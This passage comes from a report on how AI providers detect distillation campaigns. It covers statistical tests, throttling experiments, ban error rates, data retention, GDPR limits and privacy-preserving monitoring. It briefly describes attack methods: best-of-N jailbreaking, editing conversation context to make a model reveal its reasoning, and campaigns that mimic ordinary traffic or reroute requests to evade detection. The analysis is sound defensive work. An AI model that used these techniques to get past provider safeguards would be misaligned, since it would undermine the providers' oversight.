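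Testing many groups also produces matches by chance. If a provider tests 50 unconnected groups and allows a 1% error for each, it has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. To reduce that chance, it can divide the permitted error by the number of tests, which here means requiring a *p*-value below 0.0002. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Both methods control only mistakes about whether the accounts are linked, so a company whose ten accounts share software can still trigger an alarm.

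Starting from accounts that another alarm has tied to extraction avoids much of this problem, provided that the first alarm was right.

### Evidence that builds up over time

A provider doesn't have to decide after one day's records. Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) describes how to keep watching until the evidence is strong enough. In a simple version for campaigns, the provider does the following:

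1. It calculates how much more likely the day's records would be if a campaign were running than if none were.
2. It adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to a running total.
3. It raises an alarm when the total reaches ln(1/*α*), where *α* is the false-alarm probability it will accept.

If *D* is the average amount that a campaign adds to the total each day, the expected delay is about

ln(1/*α*)/*D*

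With *α* at 0.01 and *D* at 0.5, the delay is 4.6/0.5, or about 9 days. A campaign that looks more like ordinary traffic has a smaller *D*, and halving *D* doubles the delay. If the campaign's records have exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones, *D* is zero and waiting longer does not help detect it.

Waiting longer can greatly reduce false alarms. Lowering *α* from one in 100 to one in a million only triples the delay, to about 28 days. If the provider ran this test on each of 10 million innocent accounts, it would expect up to 100,000 false alarms at the first setting and up to 10 at the second. The formula assumes that the days are independent and that the provider knows what a campaign's records would look like, so real delays will usually be longer.

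Sequential tests can also be fast. Jaeyeon Jung and colleagues used one in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2004) to catch port scans, in which someone tries to connect to many computers in search of an open service. They assumed that 80% of an honest user's attempts to reach a new computer succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's. Each failure therefore makes a scan four times as likely relative to honest use, and each success makes it a quarter as likely. With a threshold of 99 to 1, four failures in a row are enough to raise an alarm, since 4⁴ is 256. On real traffic, the test typically needed four or five attempts.

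AI providers rarely get such clear evidence from a single request. Khilar gives a formula for the evidence in a customer's choice of subject. If a share *p* of ordinary queries concerns a subject and a campaign raises that share to *c*, each query adds on average

*c* ln(*c*/*p*) + (1 − *c*) ln((1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*))

Maths makes up 1.48% of the ordinary queries in WildChat. The table applies the formula to a campaign that sends 1,640 queries a week, with *α* at 0.01.

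| Maths questions in the campaign | Evidence per query | Queries needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.42 | about 3 | 20 minutes |
| 10% | 0.11 | about 42 | 4 hours |
| 3% | 0.0061 | about 750 | 3 days |
| 2% | 0.00084 | about 5,500 | over 3 weeks |

These times are for an ideal monitor that is given the list of accounts to watch. Khilar's least detectable campaign was also half maths questions, and the hollowed detector caught it in only 4% of weeks. Most of the difficulty is therefore in finding the accounts. Payment or network links can help more than a better content test, because the provider can use them to decide whose queries to combine.

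Khilar's 1% weekly thresholds limit false alarms for one check of the data, but a provider that checks every week runs the risk of a false alarm each time. In the later WildChat weeks, a quarter of the runs without a campaign produced an alarm within 16 weeks.

Anytime-valid tests keep the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit however long the provider watches. Khilar used a test martingale, which works like a series of bets against the claim that there is no campaign. The provider starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets part of it each week at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If there is no campaign, the stake doesn't tend to grow and has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the provider raises the alarm at 100.

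This protection delays detection. Khilar's plain-matrix detector typically caught the maths campaign in week 1 with ordinary thresholds and in week 3 with the anytime-valid test. In those two extra weeks, the gain of the small model trained on the answers rose from 8.8 to 12.7 percentage points. When half the campaign's questions were ordinary, the typical delay on the development weeks grew from 3 weeks to 15. Khilar didn't run the anytime-valid test with the hollowed detector and calls the delay for that combination the most important number missing from the study.

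### What "real time" can mean

Google said in February that it had recognised an extraction attempt in real time. How soon a provider can detect a campaign depends on the evidence it uses. Most of the detection times below come from the experiments in earlier sections, but those for delayed answers and for timing with no known accounts are estimates from Khilar's formulas.

| Evidence | When it is available |
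|---|---|
| A classifier's score for one request | Before the customer sees the answer |
| A payment card already used by a banned account | When the customer enters the card |
| Near-copies of earlier queries | After two to seven queries in most of Blacklight's image tests |
| An unusual mix of requests | When the window is full, for example after 1,500 requests |
| Timing, starting from known campaign accounts | 10 to 20 minutes for some types of software |
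| Delayed answers on suspected accounts | 12 minutes if the clients' pauses vary by up to a second, 19 hours if they vary by up to 15 seconds |
| Timing, with no known accounts | 3 to 33 hours for a strong pattern among 100,000 accounts |
| Groups whose questions shift together | One to three weeks for a narrow campaign |

Alibaba's accounts at their peak would have filled a window of 1,500 requests in about 43 seconds, and the accounts in Moonshot's relay in a little over an hour. A single relay account sending six requests a day would take more than eight months. The two shorter times are possible only if the provider already knows which accounts to put in the window.

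Only the first two kinds of evidence in the table can reliably stop a request before the answer goes out. The others limit how much a campaign collects after it has started.

### Choosing a response

A provider can act on weak evidence if the action does little harm. Let *B* be the harm that a response prevents when the account belongs to a campaign, and *H* the harm it does when the account is innocent. The response is worthwhile if the probability of a campaign is above

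*H*/(*H* + *B*)

If a wrongful suspension does nine times as much harm as a correct one prevents, the provider should be at least 90% sure before suspending an account. If closer logging does a twentieth as much harm as it prevents, 5% is enough. With these invented ratios, the detector with 8% precision would justify closer logging, but even the detector with 68% precision would not justify automatic suspension.

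The ratings below are rough judgements about a typical business customer.

| Response | How fast it works | How easily the provider can reverse it | Harm to an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer logging | Immediately, but it stops nothing | Easily, by deleting the extra records | Loss of privacy |
| Lower rate limit | Immediately | Easily | Slower work, which may break an automated product |
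| Identity check | Hours or days | Partly, since the customer has already shown a document | Effort, and loss of access if the customer can't comply |
| Blocked output | Before the answer arrives | Easily for later requests | A lost answer |
| Suspension | Immediately | Easily, but the outage has already happened | The customer's service stops |
| Ban of a whole cluster | Immediately, for every known account | Slowly, if each owner has to appeal | One mistaken link can cut off many customers |

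Anthropic uses several of these measures together. According to its September report, it blocks requests and bans the associated accounts when it is confident that they belong to a distillation campaign. When the signs are weaker, it may ask for proof of identity first. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that it caps usage and charges for blocked queries.

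Charging for blocked requests makes repeated attempts expensive, but it also makes a false alarm more harmful, because an honest customer can pay for a request and receive nothing. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic has billed for some requests blocked before an answer since 24 September, in cases where it estimates its filters' error rate at below 0.1%.

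Other measures apply to everyone, so the provider doesn't need to identify a campaign. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created since 31 August can't change certain parts of the earlier conversation. Anthropic says that editing this context is a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Nobody loses an account through such a rule, but it slightly inconveniences many honest customers. KultureGeek reports that some developers had to adapt their software.

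A visible block gives an operator information about the detector, but an honest customer needs it to notice the mistake and complain. If the service silently reduces quality instead, the customer may conclude that the model is bad at the task. In June the software developer Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's description of a safeguard against using Fable 5 for certain AI development work. The safeguard makes the model less effective, and the user is not told. Anthropic said that its interventions against distillation, by contrast, are visible.

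A response should sometimes target something smaller than an account. If a thief is using a company's key, suspending the company's account would punish the victim. Revoking the key stops the theft and lets the company continue with a new one.

A relay account poses the opposite problem, because it may serve many people. Anthropic's September report describes one that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Banning that account ends the violation of Anthropic's terms but also cuts off all of those customers.

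Banning a whole cluster is riskiest when the links that define it are weak. In one of Khilar's tests, the program started from a fifth of a campaign's keys and ranked the other keys by timing. For software that sends each request on the least busy key, only 29% of the top-ranked keys belonged to the campaign, so banning them all would have blocked mostly unrelated keys.

Moving cautiously also gives a campaign time to collect more data. Alibaba's accounts collected up to 125,000 exchanges an hour. A provider can reduce how much is collected by lowering the rate limits on a suspected cluster while it investigates, and suspend the accounts only if the evidence holds up.

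### Throttling a group to see where its work goes

Lowering the rate limit on one group of accounts can also provide evidence, because a campaign's software may move the requests it can't send to another group. According to Khilar, the US advisory of September described campaigns that switch routes automatically. Alibaba's traffic shifted similarly when Anthropic banned its first pool of accounts.

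A single switch after a ban could be a coincidence, so Khilar proposes repeating the experiment at random times:

1. The provider selects a suspicious group and divides the coming months into blocks, such as weeks.
2. It randomly chooses the blocks in which to throttle the group, meaning that it slows or limits the group's requests.
3. It measures whether other accounts take on more of the same work in the throttled blocks.
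4. It compares the result with what every other possible choice of blocks would have given.

Like the test with delayed answers, this test doesn't depend on an estimate of normal traffic, so seasonal changes and a contaminated reference can't bias it. In Khilar's simulations with WildChat conversations, it caught every campaign that reassigned its throttled work.

Throttling in randomly chosen weeks is slow. If the provider throttles three weeks out of six, there are only 20 ways to choose them, so the *p*-value can't be lower than 5%. Lowering that minimum to about 0.1% takes twelve weeks, with six throttled, which gives 924 possible choices. The provider can instead delay individual answers at random, which gives it thousands of choices in an hour but detects only software that waits for one answer before sending the next request.

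Legitimate teams also move work when a service slows down, and a company may have a backup account for this purpose. In Khilar's simulations, such a team set off the test 82% to 98% of the time. The test had correctly found that the accounts shared work, so a lower *p*-value wouldn't have cleared them. The provider would still need billing records or an explanation from the customer. Throttling also slows any innocent account wrongly included in the group, possibly for half of a three-month experiment.

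### The two-hour bans and the 0.1% error rate

Khilar's timing preprint cites a false-positive rate below 0.1% for deployed classifiers that have banned tens of thousands of accounts, "often in less than two hours" from when an account joined its campaign. These figures come from Anthropic's post of 12 October.

News reports on the post indicate that the error rate applies to the classifiers and the two-hour figure to account bans. The Tribune gives the error rate for a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and lists account bans as a separate part of the defence. KultureGeek gives the rate for the classifiers and the two-hour figure for the bans. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, quotes the rate for Anthropic's "safety system" as a whole. None of these reports says that fewer than 0.1% of bans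 are wrong, although Khilar's sentence is easy to read that way.

They also don't state the rate's denominator. A false-positive rate is normally the share of harmless cases that a classifier flags, and this classifier judges requests, so the denominator is most likely harmless requests. The choice of denominator makes a large difference, as these invented totals show.

| If the rate is a share of | Invented total | Errors at 0.1% |
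|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 1 billion a day | 1 million blocked requests a day |
| Innocent accounts | 10 million | 10,000 flagged accounts |
| Banned accounts | 30,000 | 30 wrongful bans |

On the first reading, a company that sends 1,000 harmless requests a day could have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block each day, if errors occurred at random. In practice, errors probably fall mostly on customers whose work resembles extraction. The figures Willison quoted for the silent safeguard are more informative because they cover both traffic and organisations. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all organisations sent the same amount of traffic, it would affect at least 30% of the traffic from those organisations.

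The two-hour figure can only describe accounts that Anthropic banned, since accounts it never caught have no ban time to measure. The word "often" leaves unclear what share of the bans were that fast, and Khilar drops the word later in the preprint. KultureGeek says "sometimes" and measures from the start of an operation, whereas Khilar measures from when each account joins.

The reported cases suggest that a provider could catch busy accounts this quickly from their requests alone. At the campaign's peak, an Alibaba account sent about 70 requests in two hours, which gives a classifier plenty to examine. An account in Moonshot's relay sent about one request every four hours, so to ban most of those accounts within two hours, a provider would have to rely on registration, payment or network records, or on links to accounts it had already identified.

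KultureGeek points out that the results come from Anthropic's own measurements, not an independent audit. Outside testers tried to get past the classifiers, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. Such tests reveal attacks that the classifiers miss, but provide little information about how often the classifiers block honest customers.

The same caution applies to the reported 90% to 99% reduction in the data that distillers collect, which Anthropic attributes to "early evidence". The company counts the reasoning tokens extracted on its own platform, so the figure excludes any extraction it fails to recognise. KultureGeek adds that the drop doesn't show whether attackers have given up or moved to other providers.

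### Wrongful bans and appeals

To estimate how many bans are wrong, an outsider would need at least the number of appeals and how many succeeded. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, but gives neither figure.

Even complete appeal statistics would probably understate the errors, because innocent customers may not appeal if opening another account or switching to a competitor is easier. Suppose the provider in the example at the start of this section banned all 31,576 flagged accounts, 9,976 of which belonged to innocent customers. If a third of those customers appealed and reviewers reinstated 90% of them, the provider would reverse about 3,000 bans. It might then report that 9% of its bans had been wrong, when the true share was 32%.

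A provider can get a better estimate of its error rate by investigating a random sample of its bans, whether or not the customers complained. With 400 cases and a true error rate of 32%, the estimate would usually be within 5 percentage points of the true rate. This works only if the investigators use evidence that the detector didn't, such as a conversation with the customer. If they only look again at the similarities between prompts, they are likely to repeat the detector's mistakes.

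Commercial incentives give honest customers some protection. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has turned away revenue equivalent to trillions of paid tokens, so the company loses money when it blocks paying customers by mistake. But it has little financial incentive to correct a mistake that affects a small customer, whose payments may be worth less than the staff time needed to investigate an appeal.

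A provider also has to decide what counts as a wrongful ban. Anthropic doesn't allow access from China, so a student there who uses Claude through a relay breaks its rules without distilling anything. If a distillation detector flags the student's account, the provider could count the ban as correct under the regional rule but as a false alarm for distillation. Anthropic's September report describes two researchers' work on toxins as potentially dangerous but also useful for medicine, yet the formal ground for banning their accounts in May was that they had broken its regional rules. A provider that wants to measure how accurate its distillation detector is therefore has to record separately why it suspected an account and which rule it enforced.

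## Retention, human review and the privacy of ordinary users

A slow campaign shows up only in records pooled over weeks, and almost everyone in those records is innocent. Suppose again that a provider serves a billion requests a day and that one in 10,000 comes from a campaign. Thirty days of text then contain about 3 million campaign requests and 29.997 billion others. The provider can't delete the others early, because it doesn't yet know which they are and needs ordinary traffic for comparison.

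### How the records can hurt people

People tell chatbots about their illnesses and paste in unpublished code. According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed customers' messages to Claude. Those customers had no reason to read Anthropic's privacy policy.

Cutting retention from 30 days to 3 reduces the loss by 90% if a thief copies the stored text once. It helps much less if the thief also copies new traffic for the next 60 days, because they then get 63 days of text instead of 90.

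Employees may also read conversations. A test like Liu and colleagues' would raise roughly 2,000 false alarms a day, each covering a window of 1,500 requests, or 3 million requests a day from honest customers. Analysts would read only a small sample, but the alarms would give them a reason to open any of those requests.

Linking accounts can harm people who only share a university network or a VPN with a campaign, since they may be banned too. A correct link can also do harm. For example, someone who keeps a separate account for questions about a violent partner has good reason not to want it linked to their work account.

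Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore reversed about 3% of appealed bans but only 0.1% of all bans, mainly because few people appealed. These figures cover every kind of violation, so they don't give an error rate for linkage or for distillation detectors.

An identity check links a user's legal name to everything they have asked through the account, and the identity documents attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

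Self-censorship is the hardest of these harms to measure. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. This is only indirect evidence about chatbots, because a company looking for model copying differs from a government looking for terrorists. But a person asking about a toxin or a software flaw may not know whether the company or the government will see the question.

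### What providers keep and who may read it

Thirty days is the most common limit for retaining API text. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* promises automatic deletion within that time, with exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that conversation content is "not retained by default" except for the most capable models, but it also calls the 30-day setting standard. A customer would have to check its contract to know which applies.

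ConductAtlas recorded a change to OpenAI's enterprise privacy terms on 18 July 2026. The terms now apply the 30-day retention limit to all API endpoints, apart from documented exceptions, and list identifying abuse as a reason. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, an answer from a Microsoft employee (Singh, 2025), gave the same limit for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. In 2025, Google's policy for its Gemini API set the limit at 55 days.

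According to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic removes a consumer's chat from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it, but sets no fixed limit for chats the user keeps. If the user allows training on their chats, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years.

The table covers business customers.

| Service | Text kept by default | Who may read it | Access to zero retention |
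|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | For Fable and Mythos, a few approved reviewers, for example after a flag | Through the sales team, but normally not for Fable or Mythos |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Staff, unless the customer has zero retention | With OpenAI's prior approval |
| Microsoft Azure, OpenAI models | Up to 30 days (as of 2025) | Authorised staff, for flagged text | Managed customers may apply |
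| Amazon Bedrock | All Fable traffic, flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, nothing for Opus 4.8 | AWS, where necessary, for Fable | Depends on the model |
| Google Cloud, Claude models | 30 days for Fable and Mythos | Google's terms let it share Fable and Mythos text with Anthropic | On request where Anthropic manages the service, but normally not for Fable or Mythos |

Anthropic may keep flagged text much longer than other text, for up to two years, and the classifier scores for up to seven. The two-year limit applies even to customers with zero retention, so a false alarm still harms privacy after any suspension ends. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of a billion daily requests and the provider kept each one for two years, it would be holding about 730 million innocent requests.

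OpenAI makes a narrower exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report apparent cases.

The rules on human review are meant to stop staff from browsing conversations. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read retained conversations by default. An approved reviewer can get access when, for example, an automated system flags something, and each access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* described a similar system in 2024. After getting a manager's approval, reviewers used secured workstations to look up individual flagged requests by number. For services deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers were also located there.

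Rules like these work better for reviewing a single dangerous request than for investigating a campaign. To decide whether forty accounts belong together, an analyst has to read requests that no classifier flagged, including some from accounts that turn out to be unconnected. Microsoft's rule would protect the customers who hold those unconnected accounts, but the analyst would see only part of the pattern. Microsoft also says it may capture a sample of a customer's prompts and answers after a flag, which gives reviewers more context but exposes more of the customer's text.

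### How the rules for the strongest models changed in 2026

On 9 June Anthropic began requiring that text from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 be retained for 30 days on every platform that offers them. The change affected only organisations that had zero retention, since Anthropic already kept everyone else's text. One reason Anthropic gave was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. That example supports comparing requests but gives little reason to keep them for a month, since an actor can send hundreds of variations in an afternoon. Anthropic's other examples, espionage and data extortion, better justify long retention.

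Banks, hospitals and law firms objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the requirement led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use. According to Anthropic, many firms would have had to notify their customers and rewrite contracts before another company could hold their data. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and wanted their own staff to do any reviewing.

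By contrast, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August, an automated system that looks for patterns across a customer's interactions while the customer holds either the text or the encryption keys. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI learns only the risk's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer.

Anthropic followed on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the monitoring records in the customer's cloud storage. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention for internal business applications. The public beta opened on 23 November. By then Anthropic had extended the 30-day rule to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

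The meaning of "zero retention" has changed. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers who use the new system must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but Anthropic doesn't hold them. On Anthropic's own platform, zero retention covers requests through the main messaging interface but doesn't automatically cover uploaded files or batch jobs, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

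The new arrangement also makes the customer responsible for investigating. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how the system sends the customer a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. This works well if someone has stolen the customer's key or an employee is misusing the service, because the customer wants to know. But if the customer is running the campaign, it is investigating itself. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't read the conversations behind it, so the arrangement's effectiveness depends heavily on which organisations Anthropic accepts as eligible.

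Separate storage also makes cross-customer campaigns harder to find. A scan of one company's records can reveal a pattern within that company, but if an actor probes a model through five companies' chatbots, somebody has to compare the records of all five. Alerts that give only a category and a severity provide little to compare. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that require the wider view, but its preview did not explain how the system would connect accounts belonging to different customers.

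These zero-retention options don't cover people who use a chatbot on their own account. OpenAI designed its zero-retention safety system for eligible business and API customers, and zero retention doesn't apply to the Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's consumer plans aren't eligible either.

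### What a provider can still detect without the text

A provider that deletes text immediately can't use most of the content methods in earlier sections. It can't compare last week's prompts with today's, or recheck old prompts when it learns of a new technique. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios an example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Checking either conversation alone may reveal nothing wrong.

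The provider can compare two requests only if it has the text of both, so the loss grows quickly as more of a campaign passes through customers with zero retention. If half of the campaign's requests pass through such customers, the provider can compare only a quarter of the pairs.

Real-time classifiers still work under zero retention. According to a reply on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, these automated checks may lead to enforcement for severe or repeated abuse. The provider can also record a score for each request if the contract allows it, but Park and colleagues' results suggest that scores alone would do little to help it link accounts.

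Analysts can still use payment records and request times to link accounts. Without the text, however, they may be unable to tell whether the linked accounts belong to a distillation campaign or a legitimate business.

Errors also become harder to correct. Microsoft warned in 2025 that abuse detection "may be less accurate" without human review. OpenAI lets customers share their own records when they appeal, so an honest business can clear itself, but doing so means disclosing the text it wanted to protect. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details about how the system would handle false positives.

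Zero retention may hinder the detection of distillation campaigns less than these limits suggest. Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation, through its sales staff, and OpenAI requires approval. An operator with thousands of fraudulent accounts would find it hard to get zero retention for many of them, so most of the campaign's text should remain in the ordinary 30-day records. The main gaps are stolen keys, chatbots built by approved customers, and cloud services that keep no text for a given model.

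### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. That includes most stored conversations, even when the provider's direct customer is a company.

A provider needs a legal basis for monitoring. Consent is impractical, since campaign operators would refuse it. The usual alternative is legitimate interest, under Article 6 of the GDPR. The provider must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The regulation's preamble lists fraud prevention and network security as possible legitimate interests. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold members' data, that a purely commercial interest can qualify too. Preventing a rival from copying a model could therefore count as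 a lawful interest, and the dispute would be about whether the monitoring is necessary and whether people's rights outweigh that interest.

Article 5 then limits what the provider does with the records:

- **Purpose limitation** means that a provider that collects text to find cyber attacks can't freely reuse it for any other purpose. Looking for distillation, or for people who break a regional access rule, has to be compatible with the original purpose or have a basis of its own.
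- **Data minimisation** means collecting only what the purpose requires. If request times are enough to rule out a link, the provider has little justification for opening the conversations.
- **Storage limitation** means keeping the data no longer than necessary. The provider has to be able to justify its period, and "30 days is common" would be a weak justification.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveals a user's health, religion or politics unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not among the exceptions. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about Meta, that a collection of data counts as sensitive if it contains even one sensitive item that the company can't separate from the rest. How this applies to scanning chat logs for abuse is unsettled.

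A provider's legal duties also depend on whether it acts as a data processor or a controller. Anthropic describes itself as the processor for most of its API services, which means it handles data on its customers' instructions. But a provider that pools many customers' text to protect its own model is pursuing its own purpose, and under Article 28, a processor that decides the purpose itself takes on all the duties of a controller.

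Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where an exception allows such a decision, for example because a contract requires it, the person can usually demand human review and contest the outcome. Losing a hobby account may not be significant enough, but a freelance programmer who loses the tool they work with has a stronger case. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply when one AI provider bans an account because of a risk score from another.

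The EU's AI Act, by contrast, gives providers some reason to keep and monitor users' conversations, though not a strong one. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models' security. The accompanying Code of Practice commits its signatories to watch for such risks after a model's release. Neither sets a period for keeping users' conversations. The Act's requirement to keep logs for at least six months applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Code's main risks are weapons, cyber attacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI, so it gives a provider better grounds for monitoring attacks than the copying of answers.

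### A court order that suspended deletion

Companies that promise to delete user data usually make an exception for legal obligations, and the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI shows how large that exception can become. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. The Times and other publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles.

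OpenAI had been removing deleted chats within 30 days. The order required it to keep them, along with API traffic, for people who had no part in the case. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with zero retention, or its Enterprise and Edu plans. The duty to save new output ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. In November the judge ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

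These logs were unrelated to misuse detection, but a court could issue the same kind of order for text stored for detection. Anthropic's rule for its strongest models also allows it to keep data longer when the law requires. Moving the records to the customer's cloud doesn't remove the risk, since a court can order the customer to preserve them.

### How long is long enough?

Anthropic has made the strongest case for retention. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that its 30-day rule would be unpopular and might lose it business, but called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic adopted the rule despite the risk of losing its largest customers to a competitor, which is some evidence that it believed its own argument.

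One of its cases supports a window of about this length. Criminals misused a stolen API key for three weeks. If the provider had discovered the misuse only at the end and had kept seven days of text, it could have reconstructed the last third of what they did. With 30 days of text, it could have reconstructed all of it and warned every target. The key's owner would probably want the longer retention too.

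According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), Anthropic has argued only for storing data for "a meaningful period of time", not for 30 days specifically. The lack of a justification for 30 days would matter under the GDPR. A calculation is unlikely to produce a natural cut-off, because the benefit of each extra day shrinks gradually. In a two-sample test on steady traffic, extending retention from 30 days to 120 would allow detection of campaigns half as concentrated, but would put four times as many conversations at risk.

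Detection also doesn't always need the text of past conversations. Khilar's content monitor, for example, uses only summary statistics from its four reference weeks, which a provider could keep after deleting the conversations.

OpenAI has twice argued against retention. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said in 2025 that the demand in the New York Times case that it keep users' data conflicted with the company's privacy commitments. In August 2026, OpenAI claimed that Private Safety Processing could find patterns over time without giving its staff access to the text. It had commercial reasons for both positions, as a defendant in the first case and as a competitor for Anthropic's customers in the second. Its preview of Private Safety Processing gave no detection or false-alarm rates. OpenAI accepts Anthropic's main premise that a provider needs context from several interactions,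 so the two companies disagree more about who should hold the text and who may read it than about whether to store it.

Anthropic's record doesn't settle whether its retention rule is necessary. Its September report covers misuse of its older models, and only one distillation case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. A critic could say that Anthropic found the other cases without abolishing zero retention. Anthropic could reply that Fable 5 had been available for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and always under the retention rule, so the shortage of cases doesn't show that the rule was unnecessary.

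The temporary exemptions are harder to reconcile with the word "essential". Less than three months after introducing the rule, Anthropic let eligible customers use the same models with zero retention. The best defence of the exemptions is that a bank using Claude for its own internal work is a far smaller risk than an account opened yesterday with a virtual card. That is a good argument for basing retention on how much the provider knows about a customer, but such a policy would keep the most text from new and poorly verified accounts. Many of those belong to private individuals who, unlike the banks, had no chance to negotiate.

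## Monitoring with less personal data

A provider can reduce privacy risks by monitoring with records that reveal less about its customers. It can disguise identifiers, store numbers instead of text, have a program read the text instead of a person, or add noise to the results. Each of these methods makes some campaigns harder to find.

### Identifiers that change every month

A keyed hash takes a secret key as well as the identifier, so a thief who copies only the table of hashes can't recover the identifiers by hashing every possible network address. Analysts can see that two accounts used the same card but can't see the card number. Anyone who holds the key can still test guesses, so the provider should keep the key on a separate system.

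If the key never changes, the table becomes a permanent record of who shares what with whom. To prevent this, the provider can rotate the key, replacing it at fixed intervals and destroying the old one. Suppose the key changes on the first of each month and three accounts register with the same card.

| Account | Registered | Stored value for the card |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 March | 7c1e |
| B | 20 March | 7c1e |
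| C | 4 April | b390 |

The provider can link A to B but not B to C, although B and C registered closer together. If a key lasts *P* days and two accounts register *d* days apart, the chance that they register under the same key is 1 − *d*/*P*. With a 30-day key, that chance is 67% for accounts registered 10 days apart and zero for accounts registered 30 or more days apart. Rotation therefore makes it much harder to link the accounts of an operator who opens a few each month, but only slightly harder to link those of an operator who opens thousands in a week.

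Overlapping keys would recover some of these links. If the provider stored a second value for each card, under a key that changes on the 16th, any two registrations up to about 15 days apart would share at least one value. But a card that appears often would also link each period to the next, which largely defeats the purpose of changing keys. The provider also has to rotate the account numbers in these records, because a constant account number would link the periods in the same way.

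Some detectors work almost as well with less personal data. Khilar's content monitor compares each week's accounts with pooled statistics from earlier weeks and never follows one account from week to week. Weekly keys would therefore leave its alarms unchanged, but analysts couldn't tell whether the accounts they suspect this week were also suspects last week.

To recognise a banned customer who returns with the same card, the provider has to keep that card's details and hash them again each time it changes the key. Key rotation therefore protects everyone except the people the provider has banned, whether rightly or by mistake.

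### Embeddings instead of text

A provider can delete the text of a request and keep its embedding. The provider can still search for near matches, run two-sample tests and look for groups whose questions shift together, but it can't read old requests to check an alarm or re-embed them with a better model.

A casual reader can't read the original text from an embedding, but someone who steals the embedding may be able to reconstruct it. According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), early attacks recovered a text's words but not their order. In 2023 Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, which reconstructs whole sentences. One model makes a first guess at the text. A second model compares the guess and its embedding with the stolen embedding, then corrects the guess, and can repeat this several times. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) reports that vec2text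 recovered 92% of texts exactly in the strongest setting.

Those texts were 32 tokens long, about the length of a short question. The figure doesn't apply to a prompt of several hundred tokens, because its embedding represents much more text with the same few hundred numbers. But short questions about an illness or a crime are some of the most sensitive things people send, so a provider should treat stored embeddings as personal data.

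A provider can partly protect embeddings by multiplying them all by the same secret rotation matrix. This leaves the distances between them unchanged, so methods based on distance still work, but a thief can't feed the stolen numbers directly to an inversion model. The protection fails if the thief can match enough stolen embeddings to known texts, such as their own past requests. For embeddings of 384 numbers, 384 suitable pairs are enough to calculate the matrix.

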